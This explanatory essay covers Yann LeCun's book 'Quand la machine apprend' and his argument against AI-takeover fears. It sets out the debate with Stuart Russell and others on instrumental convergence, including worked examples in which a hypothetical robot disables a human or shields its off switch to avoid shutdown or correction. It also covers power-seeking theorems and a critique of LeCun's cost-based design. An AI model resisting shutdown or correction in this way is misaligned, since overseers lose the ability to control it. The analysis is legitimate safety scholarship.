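# Yann LeCun's "Quand la machine apprend" and his case against fears of an AI takeover

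## The 2019 book and its account of how machines learn

*Quand la machine apprend* ("When the machine learns") is a book by the French-American computer scientist Yann LeCun, published in Paris by Odile Jacob on 16 October 2019. Part memoir and part textbook, it explains deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI. Deep learning trains networks of many layers of simple numerical units by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce errors. LeCun also discusses the dangers of AI. He treats the fear of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, as a projection of human nature onto machines.

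LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University when the book appeared. Less than seven months earlier, he had shared the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Association for Computing Machinery honoured the three for making deep neural networks an essential part of computing (Lepetit, 2019, *Yann Le Cun, prix Turing 2018*).

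The book's cover spells the author's name Yann Le Cun, in two words. He changed the spelling to LeCun in the United States, where computers kept treating "Le" as a middle name and a citation index listed him as "Y. L. Cun". The publisher's English catalogue lists the book as *When Machines Learn* (Le Cun, 2019). By May 2025, LeCun's home page listed Chinese, Japanese and Russian translations, and a Hungarian one came out the same year. LeCun does not seem to have published a revised French edition. Osman (2025), in *Könyv- és folyóiratszemle*, checked a puzzling passage in the Hungarian translation against the French and found that it matched, so readers who buy the book now will probably get the science of 2019.

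The book's ten chapters fall into three blocks, as Ishii (2022) notes in *ディープラーニング 学習する機械*, a review of the Japanese edition. The first two chapters introduce AI and tell LeCun's life to about 2010. Chapters 3 to 7 explain the technique, from the simplest learning machines to the systems of the late 2010s. The last three chapters cover the Facebook years, the future of research, and social questions such as jobs, weapons, bias and machine consciousness.

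### From Les Houches to Facebook

LeCun came to the subject by accident in 1980, when, as an engineering student, he read the transcript of a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget over whether language is innate. One contributor, Seymour Papert, praised the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the 1950s, although he had co-written the book that ended most research on such machines in the late 1960s. LeCun told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that he then spent his free Wednesday afternoons in a research library looking for more on the subject, and found that almost nobody in the West still worked on it.

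He went ahead anyway, on a grant from his engineering school. Bloch (2024), in *Un livre de Yann Le Cun*, retells the book's account of a marginal Paris laboratory with more or less squatted rooms and one salvaged computer. In February 1985 LeCun gave a talk at a symposium at Les Houches, in the French Alps, which he describes in the book as the real turning point in his career. There he met the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and members of a new neural network group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Bell Labs hired him three years later.

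Ishii's review also traces LeCun's friendship with Hinton to Les Houches. LeCun gave Mitchell a slightly different account, in which he met Sejnowski early in 1985 and Hinton late that year. He had wanted to meet Hinton for some time, having read one of his papers. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that Hinton wrote the paper in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. In 1987 LeCun joined Hinton's laboratory in Toronto for a year.

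At Bell Labs, the group gave LeCun a large computer and about 5,000 training images of handwritten zip code digits, a huge collection in 1988. Within two months, his network beat every earlier result on them. Commercial cheque readers followed, and LeCun estimated in *Yann LeCun's Home Page* that a system he helped develop read 10 percent of all cheques written in the United States.

The historian Harry Law gives a less heroic account in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* (2023). The US Postal Service collected and sorted the images, and postal workers corrected the systems' mistakes. Law argues that by describing the networks in terms of brains and perception, the researchers and the company hid how much human labour the "recognition" needed. His argument is slightly awkward for LeCun, who later accused others of reading human traits into machines.

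Then neural networks went out of fashion. LeCun's colleague Vladimir Vapnik had helped develop support vector machines, a rival method, with much tidier mathematics, for sorting data into classes. LeCun told Mitchell that the networks still performed well, and that researchers dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory. Bloch puts more weight on the computers of the time, which were too slow to run the networks easily. The two explanations are compatible, but on LeCun's account the field made an error of judgement, while on Bloch's it was partly waiting for faster computers.

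Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the department, turned the quarrel into two bets, and the book reproduces the paper they signed with LeCun. In Ishii's paraphrase, the first bet was whether anyone would find a theory by 2000 that explained how neural networks work, and the second was whether people would still be using the networks after 2000. Jackel bet yes on both, and Vapnik bet no. Vapnik won the first bet and Jackel won the second. People now use deep learning widely, but there is still no full mathematical account of why it works.

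AT&T broke itself up in 1996, and the cheque-reading project ended. LeCun worked on image compression for some years, returned to neural networks in 2002 and joined New York University in 2003. He, Hinton and Bengio began rebuilding a research community, partly by rebranding the work as "deep learning". When the field's main conference refused them an official workshop in 2007, they held an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came.

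Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify what is in photographs. They used a large network of the kind LeCun had designed, running on graphics processors. Between 2012 and 2014, according to LeCun, the leading computer vision conference went from rejecting papers that used neural networks to rejecting papers that did not.

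Mark Zuckerberg invited LeCun to his house in late 2013 and asked him to start a research laboratory at Facebook. LeCun set three conditions: the laboratory would publish its work, he would stay in New York, and he would keep his university post. Zuckerberg agreed.

### Learning by reducing error

LeCun writes in the introduction that an artificial neuron is just a mathematical function that a computer program calculates. The function multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and produces an output, and the machine learns by changing the weights.

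The smallest example has one input and one weight, and the output is their product. If the weight is 1 and the input is 2, the output is 2. If the right answer (the target) is 1, the output is too high by 1, and the squared error is 1 × 1 = 1. Squared error is the objective function here, the quantity the system is built to minimize. A person chooses the objective function before learning starts.

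The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and its sign shows which way to move the weight to reduce the error. In this example it equals 2 × (output − target) × input, which is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The number is positive, so a larger weight would mean a larger error, and the weight has to come down. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The output becomes 1.2 and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.04.

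A second step brings the weight to 0.52, close to the exact answer of 0.5, and the error to 0.0016. The step size matters, because a size of 0.3 would have moved the weight to −0.2 and raised the error to 1.96.

A network with many layers is harder to train, because the early weights affect the output only through the later layers. Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the output. Suppose the input 2 passes through a first weight of 0.5, giving 1, and then through a second weight of 2, giving an output of 2. The target is still 1.

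- At the output, the error changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2.
- The second weight received a value of 1, so its gradient is 2 × 1 = 2.
- Passing back through the second weight gives 2 × 2 = 4, the rate at which the error changes with the middle value.
- The first weight received the input 2, so its gradient is 4 × 2 = 8.

This is the chain rule of calculus, and it works for any number of layers. One pass forwards and one pass backwards produce a gradient for every weight in the network, and the program then adjusts all of them slightly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the rest as repetition, over anything from thousands to trillions of examples. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers. Without one, a chain of multiplications could do no more than a single multiplication.)

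LeCun tells Mitchell that nobody did this in the 1960s because the neurons of the time were either on or off. A tiny change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, so there was no slope to follow. In the mid-1980s, LeCun published an early relative of backpropagation that sent desired values, rather than gradients, backwards through the layers. Hinton and his colleagues' paper made the basic idea popular, though they weren't the first to have it either.

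### Convolutional networks

LeCun's best-known contribution is the convolutional network, which is designed for images. The work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel inspired it. They found that simple cells in a cat's visual system each respond to a small patch of the scene, and that complex cells combine the simple cells' signals. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had already built an artificial network on this pattern, but he did not use backpropagation to train it as a whole.

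Reusing one filter across an image greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. A filter is a small grid of weights that the program slides across the image, computing one output at each position. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total, a 5 by 5 filter fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so it produces 576 outputs. It needs only 25 weights because it uses the same ones at every position. If every output instead had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights.

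Two ideas produce this saving. The first is to connect each output only to a small patch, which cuts the count to 576 × 25 = 14,400. LeCun's doctoral network used only this idea. The second, which he added in Toronto, is to share one set of weights among all positions. Sharing makes sense because an edge or a loop looks the same anywhere in the picture, so a detector that works in one corner will work in the others. A practical network has many layers, each with many filters, and later filters detect combinations of the features that earlier ones found.

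The design also suits graphics processors, which apply one operation to many pixels at once. Bloch cites this when explaining why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not in the 1990s.

### The limits LeCun saw in 2019

LeCun stressed how limited these systems still were. A machine trained to play chess could not play Go, did not understand the moves it made, and had less sense than a stray cat. On a scale of intelligence with a mouse at 1 and a human at 100, he put the AI of the time closer to the mouse. He gave the example of a Japanese program that, by his account, outscored 80 percent of applicants on University of Tokyo entrance tests in essay writing, mathematics and English without understanding what it wrote.

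LeCun argued that AI systems lacked a world model, an internal model for predicting how the world will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. PrometheusRoot's online summary, *Quand la machine apprend*, illustrates the problem with the sentence "the sculpture doesn't fit in the box because it's too big". Readers know that "it" is the sculpture because they know how objects and boxes behave. A system without that knowledge has no basis for working this out.

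LeCun put his hope in self-supervised learning. Most systems of the 2010s learned from examples that people had labelled, such as thousands of pictures each marked "car" or "not car". In self-supervised learning, the program hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it from the rest, so nobody has to label anything. The network otherwise learns the same way, by reducing its error. LeCun had been saying something similar for years. In a press file for his lectures at the Collège de France, he said that people discover the world without supervision, and that nobody would build intelligent systems until machines could do the same.

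His record on this point was mixed by 2019. He told Mitchell that he, Hinton and Bengio had once been "obsessed" with unsupervised learning as a first stage in training deep networks, but that a few technical tricks made it unnecessary by letting backpropagation do all the training. But chapter 7 already covers BERT, a language system that learns by predicting missing words. Later systems based on that approach, trained on far more text, have since overcome several of the limits above, which are best read as a description of the machines of 2019. Osman, reviewing the book in 2025, could not reconcile some of them with the experience of chatting with ChatGPT.

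LeCun did not think the limits were permanent. In the conclusion he calls consciousness an unavoidable companion of intelligence and says he has no doubt that machines will one day become conscious. His argument for playing down the danger of a takeover therefore does not depend on machines remaining unintelligent.

### Reception

Reviewers liked the story but struggled with the mathematics. Ishii thought an interested reader would finish the book in one go and recommended it to students from high school up, while admitting that it is not easy. Osman compared it to a serious university course and advised against reading it straight through. Bloch called it lively and well written, and suggested that readers who get stuck skip from chapter 3 to chapter 8. He also found in it an implicit indictment of French universities, which had no obvious place for someone with LeCun's background.

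A reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, thought LeCun loses most of his readers at backpropagation, and so asked how people can help control a technology they do not understand. The reviewer also did not entirely share LeCun's confidence that AI would solve the problems it creates.

The sharpest complaint is about Facebook. According to PrometheusRoot, the passages on the company's AI ethics read like press releases, and LeCun never asks what happens when recommendation systems are optimized for engagement instead of truth. PrometheusRoot is a single source and not a very reliable one, since the same page attributes to the 2019 book a verdict on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. But LeCun was a senior Facebook executive when he wrote those chapters, and readers have reason to take that into account when he discusses the risks of AI.

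## The 2019 argument that machines would not want power, and Stuart Russell's reply

In the last chapter of the book, LeCun argues that the fear of an AI takeover is a projection. In his view, humans often use intelligence to get ahead of each other, so they expect an intelligent machine to do the same. PrometheusRoot reproduces the key sentence in French.

He had made the same case three years earlier, in an essay in *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), the press file for his Collège de France lectures. He wrote that we struggle to imagine an intelligent entity without human qualities and flaws because humans are our only example. Evolution gave us an instinct for self-preservation, a tendency to turn violent under threat, and a desire for resources so that we don't starve. He saw no reason for intelligent machines to have these drives unless their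 designers explicitly built them in. He called a Terminator scenario "immensely improbable".

LeCun also made some concessions in the 2016 essay. He expected future machines to have fears, pleasures and moral values, partly programmed and partly learned. He wrote that people would eventually have to solve value alignment, the problem of making a system's objectives match what people want, but he thought this was decades away. On his own account, humans want resources for a purpose, and a machine with a different purpose might need them too, an objection he would later face.

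### The argument in four steps

LeCun's reasoning is easier to examine in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Scientific American published it on 26 September 2019, twenty days before the book came out. The word "projection" comes from the book. In the essay, LeCun and Zador write that people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance", and that intelligence no more creates that drive than horns do. Their argument has four steps:

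1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
2. The human drive to dominate came from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals win social dominance and reproduce.
3. Machines did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct.
4. Machines will therefore lack these drives unless someone builds them in.

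Both sides mostly agree on the first step. Many people who fear a takeover also think a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, which is part of why they worry.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean nothing else can produce one. Similarly, rain makes streets wet, but they can also get wet without rain. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was working on a mathematical treatment of the subject at the time, later made this objection.

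Zador and LeCun support the second step with the examples of elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

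They cite no field studies for this. But if the description is right, the comparison between the sexes is decent evidence, because males and females of the same species presumably differ much more in how they fight for rank than in intelligence.

But it is evidence on a narrow question. Natural selection shaped elephants and orangutans, so we can't infer from them how a machine that did not evolve would behave. A female orangutan with no interest in rank will still try to stay alive. And one species can ruin another without any urge to dominate it, as when people clear the forest where apes live for farmland. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recall what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem": the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent.

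### Could developers and markets select for selfishness?

Some researchers reject step 3. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection after all. He applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems vary, people keep and copy some more than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish machines. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who won ImageNet with Hinton, had made a similar prediction about incorrectly programmed systems in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019.

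Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. Engineers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection works mostly through small changes that parents pass to their offspring. The two philosophers do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim, that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

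This makes step 3 hold as long as people control which systems get copied and know what they are selecting for. The second condition is harder to meet. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a company that keeps whichever system earns the most money may be selecting for traits it hasn't noticed.

### The coffee robot

Russell's reply builds on a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and does not depend on evolution. Omohundro wrote that AI systems will have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". In step 4, LeCun takes nearly the opposite view, that the drive will be absent unless someone adds it.

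Omohundro's reason is that survival helps with almost any goal. The general thesis, which researchers call instrumental convergence, holds that agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps to carry out a task) will share intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, even when their final goals are very different.

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had already told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false", because a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. When LeCun posted the Terminator essay on Facebook, he, Russell, Zador, Yoshua Bengio and others argued in the comments. A member of the forum LessWrong saved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and The Next Web (2019) reported on it two weeks later.

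Russell put his example in the form of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice. The model specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected reward. Russell's robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

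Russell gave no figures, and said the argument works for any probability, however small. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.1. If the robot leaves the human alone, the expected value is 0.9. If it presses the button first, it is certain to succeed, so the expected value is 1. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button, although nobody programmed the robot to have hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

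The obvious repair is a penalty for disabling the human. Any penalty above 0.1 is enough to make pressing the button worse than leaving it alone. But suppose the robot could also put a shield around its off switch, a possibility Zador raised in the debate, and nobody thought to penalise that. With a penalty of 0.2 for disabling the human, the expected values are:

| What the robot does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 for disabling the human |
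|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disables the human | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shields the off switch | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy is now to shield the switch. Russell told Zador that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Engineers could penalise shielding too, but then they would have to worry about other ways the robot could avoid being switched off.

The penalty is also too small to deter the machine from disabling the human whenever it is less than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. If the task is worth 10 instead of 1, leaving the human alone gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, and disabling the human gives 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The penalty of 0.2, which was large enough for the coffee task, is too small for this one.

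Zador thought Russell had picked a strange solution, since humans retaliate and attacking them is therefore risky for a robot. He compared the coffee robot that kills people to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. His objection is fair when the robot kills people, but weaker when it does something less conspicuous, such as shielding its off switch.

LeCun added that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and cited orangutans again. His claim fits the coffee model, where avoiding shutdown is worth only 0.1. But even a weak motive determines what a machine does if no other motive opposes it.

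### LeCun's five answers

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence. He gave five reasons why he thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

The first was that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. That is true, and it is a good argument for giving machines small jobs with clear endings. But the robot in Russell's example presses the button before the coffee arrives. Some jobs also have no natural end. Elliot Olds, another commenter, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

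For open-ended jobs, LeCun relied on safeguard terms, parts of the objective that penalise harmful behaviour. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. Like Russell, he thought that a machine with enough power and no constraints on its objective would do damaging things to achieve it. He said so in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an example of value misalignment.

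They disagree about how hard the safeguards are to write. Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook debate, said there were too many caveats to add each one explicitly. The unpenalised shield is a small example of this. Mallah also said that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun told Fridman that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were impractical, and that he preferred some hardwired limits, like the oath doctors take. He did not set out a detailed design until 2022.

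His third answer was that people can correct an objective that turns out to be wrong. He argued that societies have done this for millennia through education and law, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. As an example, he said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clickthroughs (how often users click on what they see) several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

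Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". Facebook's platform wasn't especially intelligent, but it was very powerful because it connected with billions of people for hours every day. The company had given it the wrong objective.

I think LeCun and Russell are each partly right. Competent engineers gave the recommendation system an objective that they later had to abandon, so LeCun was wrong to suggest that only stupid people make this mistake. They also corrected it, as he said people would. But the recommendation system had no way to resist the correction, and an agent that plans ahead might. Suppose the human has a 0.1 chance of rewriting the coffee robot's objective so that it makes tea, instead of switching it off. The expected values are the same as before, and the optimal policy is still to stop the human. Only experiments can show whether real systems behave like this, and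 those came later.

LeCun's fourth answer was that machines would be physically vulnerable. Even the most intelligent machine has to obey the laws of physics, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. He pointed out that a virus can kill you even though it is far less intelligent than you are. This argument is more reassuring for a kitchen robot than for software that can run on many computers at once. The example is also awkward for LeCun, because it shows that something can be very dangerous to humans without being intelligent at all.

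Finally, LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He said it would "win every time" given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He offered no evidence for this, and general-purpose language models have since replaced many specialised language programs. Bengio understood Russell to be objecting that the defending machines would carry weapons and could have misaligned objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

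LeCun also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other powerful ones. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces, for example, images, and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased. Training a network against a fixed discriminator doesn't work either, because the network ends up producing a single kind of output.

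### What divided them

LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He said the AI systems of 2019 were not autonomous. They learned in advance, then carried out their task with no regard to the objective. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, and until somebody did, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

Russell answered that a wrong objective will do more harm as systems get better at pursuing their objectives, and that we can see this without knowing how they will get better. He wanted researchers to stop building machines around fixed objectives. He argued that a machine that is uncertain about what people want should avoid interfering with parts of the world whose value is unclear.

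Bengio thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle value misalignment. He said it wasn't clear that they could, but that it was reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success. Russell was not willing to take the remaining existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects).

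The 99.9 percent figure came from Bengio, not LeCun or Zador. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 7.7 million lives. Someone could therefore think a takeover very unlikely and still want a great deal of work on preventing it.

LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Existential threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. LeCun's claim also fits poorly with his own earlier comment that failures to control corporations and governments are a more immediate existential threat than AI, since presumably nobody designs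 those failures.

Bengio's last comment addresses the main disagreement most directly. LeCun's method of fixing problems as they appear has worked when mistakes were limited and local. As systems become more powerful, Bengio argued, they get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives, each mistake does more harm, and people have less time to react. He also worried that a greedy or reckless person might release a dangerous system on purpose, which good safeguards in everyone else's machines would not prevent.

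### How probable is power-seeking?

Turner thought both sides of the debate were confused. Russell had described one model in which disabling the human is optimal, and LeCun and Zador had replied that people would choose better objectives. Turner argued that both sides should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about which objectives an agent might have, and then debated how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a system would learn to seek it. He did credit the essay with asking why the objectives people choose should reward power-seeking at all.

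Turner and his colleagues later proved a theorem about when power-seeking is optimal. For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to stay on. The theorem extends this kind of counting to a broad class of Markov decision processes. Roughly, a choice that leaves open all the options another does, and more, is optimal under most ways of assigning the rewards.

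This partly supports Russell's point about defaults. If people choose an objective without thinking about shutdown, they can easily end up with one that makes avoiding shutdown optimal. But engineers don't pick objectives at random, and LeCun needs them to find only one of the 6 safe assignments among the 24.

The theorem also covers only optimal policies. A system trained by deep learning may be far from optimal, or may not pursue its reward at all. Turner later warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. "Power" in the theorem means something like the ability to achieve many different goals, so a robot that avoids shutdown to make tea would count as seeking it. Predicting an AI takeover from such behavior requires further assumptions about what the system can do and whether people can stop it.

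## From 2022, a plan for machines made safe by their objectives

LeCun turned the safeguard terms of the 2019 debate into a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper he posted online in June 2022 for other researchers to comment on. He later called the approach objective-driven AI. Such a machine predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that minimise its built-in penalties, some of which enforce safety limits.

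LeCun (2017) had already sketched parts of the idea in *A Path to AI*, which described an agent whose objective was partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable. In the 2022 paper, he wrote that others had proposed almost all of its ideas before him, and that making it all work would probably take many years.

### How the machine chooses its actions

The design has four main parts:

- Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
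- The actor proposes a series of actions.
- The world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun describes as the machine's "discomfort". Lower is better.

The actor adjusts its proposed actions to lower the total cost. It uses gradients much as training does, but changes the actions instead of the weights. The machine then carries out the first action or two, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, but in LeCun's version the machine learns the world model and part of the cost.

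The cost of a state *s* is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

and the total cost of a plan with T steps is

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

where s[t] is the predicted state after t steps. IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and the machine cannot change. TC is the trainable cost, or critic. It learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so the machine doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. Another module, the configurator, can also use the critic to set subgoals.

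LeCun wanted neither learning nor "external modifications" to change the intrinsic cost, so that the machine would not drift towards bad behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with one of his 2019 answers, that people can correct a machine's objective if it turns out to be wrong. He presumably meant that nobody should be able to tamper with a running machine, but that engineers could still rewrite the cost for the next version.

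His suggestions for the intrinsic cost include pain, hunger (a low battery), "instinctive fears", curiosity, pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain. Meta AI's summary of the plan, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, also mentions violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun had argued in 2019 that machines would have no survival instinct unless someone built one in, but three years later he was proposing to build in something quite close to one.

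### A safety cost at work

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee to a table, and a child is sitting near the shortest route. That route takes 3 steps, and a detour takes 5. Each step carries a penalty of 1 because the coffee is late. The engineers add a safety penalty of 4 for each predicted state in which the coffee is within a child's reach, which happens once on the short route.

| Situation | Short route | Detour | Robot takes |
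|---|---|---|---|
| No safety cost | 3 | 5 | Short route |
| Safety cost of 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | Detour |
| Safety cost of 4, but each step costs 3 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 15 | Short route |
| Safety cost of 4, but the world model misses the child | 3 | 5 | Short route |

The safety cost changes the plan, as LeCun intended, but it can fail. If the coffee is urgent enough, the task outweighs the safety cost. Engineers can fix that by making safety a strict constraint, which rules out any plan that violates it, however urgent the task is. But the constraint doesn't help if the world model wrongly predicts that no child will be there.

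LeCun defended the strict version at a workshop in Montreal in February 2026. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes, he said that some prompt can always get around a language model's safety training, but that guardrails inside the planning loop cannot be circumvented. He called this "safe by construction".

This would be an advantage because a user could change the robot's task without touching its constraints. But the constraints apply only to actions that the machine plans. The 2022 design also has a faster mode, in which a network maps the current state to an action without using the world model or the cost. LeCun expects machines to move practised skills into this mode, as people do when they learn to drive. The fast network learns to imitate safe plans, but nothing in the basic design checks its actions before the machine takes them.

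### What should the costs be?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. He works full-time on this question for brain-like AI, and thinks the design might lead to a controllable and kind machine, but only if someone solves that problem.

Byrnes started with the drives LeCun had named. A machine that wants to avoid a low battery has a reason to worry that people won't recharge it, so it could sweet-talk them or arrange to recharge itself without permission. Pain and curiosity also give it reasons to gain control of its situation. This is Russell's coffee argument applied to LeCun's cost terms. Byrnes didn't think removing those terms would solve the problem, because a machine may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better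 solar cell also give it reasons to gain control.

The kinder drives pose a different difficulty, because a program can read a battery level but no sensor measures human joy. Byrnes guessed that engineers might pay people to score video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, train a network to copy the scores, and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. The machine could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, so that they keep thanking it. The scores might even be accurate, but the questions leave out most of what people care about.

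The scoring network and the critic could also be wrong about scenes unlike those they learned from. Planning makes such errors more dangerous because the actor searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for some strange plan, a thorough search is likely to find it.

A reader replied that the intrinsic cost would receive the machine's internal description of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that people would then have to label internal states they can't easily read. Those states would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed. Another reader suggested translating the states into ordinary text and slowing the world model's changes so people could keep up. That might work, though it would give up some of the quick learning that makes the design attractive. LeCun does not seem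 to have published a reply.

LeCun could fairly say that the paper is a sketch and that every part needs work, but Byrnes did not accept this excuse. He wrote that if someone planned to engineer a new intelligent species, we would expect them to stop until they knew how to make it care about people.

Small versions of these errors already occur in robotics. One speaker at the Montreal workshop described training robots inside a learned video model of the world. The model sometimes missed the effects of friction and force. When the researchers gave a separate reward for each stage of a task, the system got stuck at picking up the object.

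### Why LeCun calls language models a dead end

LeCun offers his design as an alternative to large language models, the deep learning systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. He argued in 2022 that making them bigger would not produce human-level AI. They work on tokens (words or pieces of words), which suits text but not video, because a video has far too many possible next images to give each a probability. He also thought they lacked a proper way to search for the best actions to reach a goal.

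By 2026 LeCun was blunter. In a lecture, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

His best-known argument is that errors compound. LeCun (2023) presented it in slides at MIT, and LeCun (2024) repeated it at Harvard. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

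P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, LeCun's formula puts the probability that a 1,000-token answer is correct at 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. He said the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is wrong in every token and the other 99 are flawless. The error rate per token is still 1 percent, yet 99 percent of the answers are correct.

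It also assumes that the model never recovers from an error. If the model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90 percent. A reliable outside check helps even if the model corrects nothing. If the model makes 100,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.00004 chance of success, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one is correct, and a proof-checking program can identify it.

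The forecast did badly in mathematics and software. In his 2023 slides, LeCun said language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as calculators. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The answers were long written proofs, which a single uncorrected error can invalidate. Coding agents built on language models now write programs, run them and fix many of the errors.

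LeCun can reply that these systems do much more than predict text. They reason at length, run programs and check their work, which may amount to the redesign he asked for. But they grew out of language models, not anything like his 2022 design.

LeCun now makes an exception for code and mathematics. At the Montreal workshop he said that reasoning in language is valid in these fields, where writing down symbols can itself produce new results. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) quotes him as saying that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that humans have accumulated. The exception is reasonable, but he did not make it in 2023.

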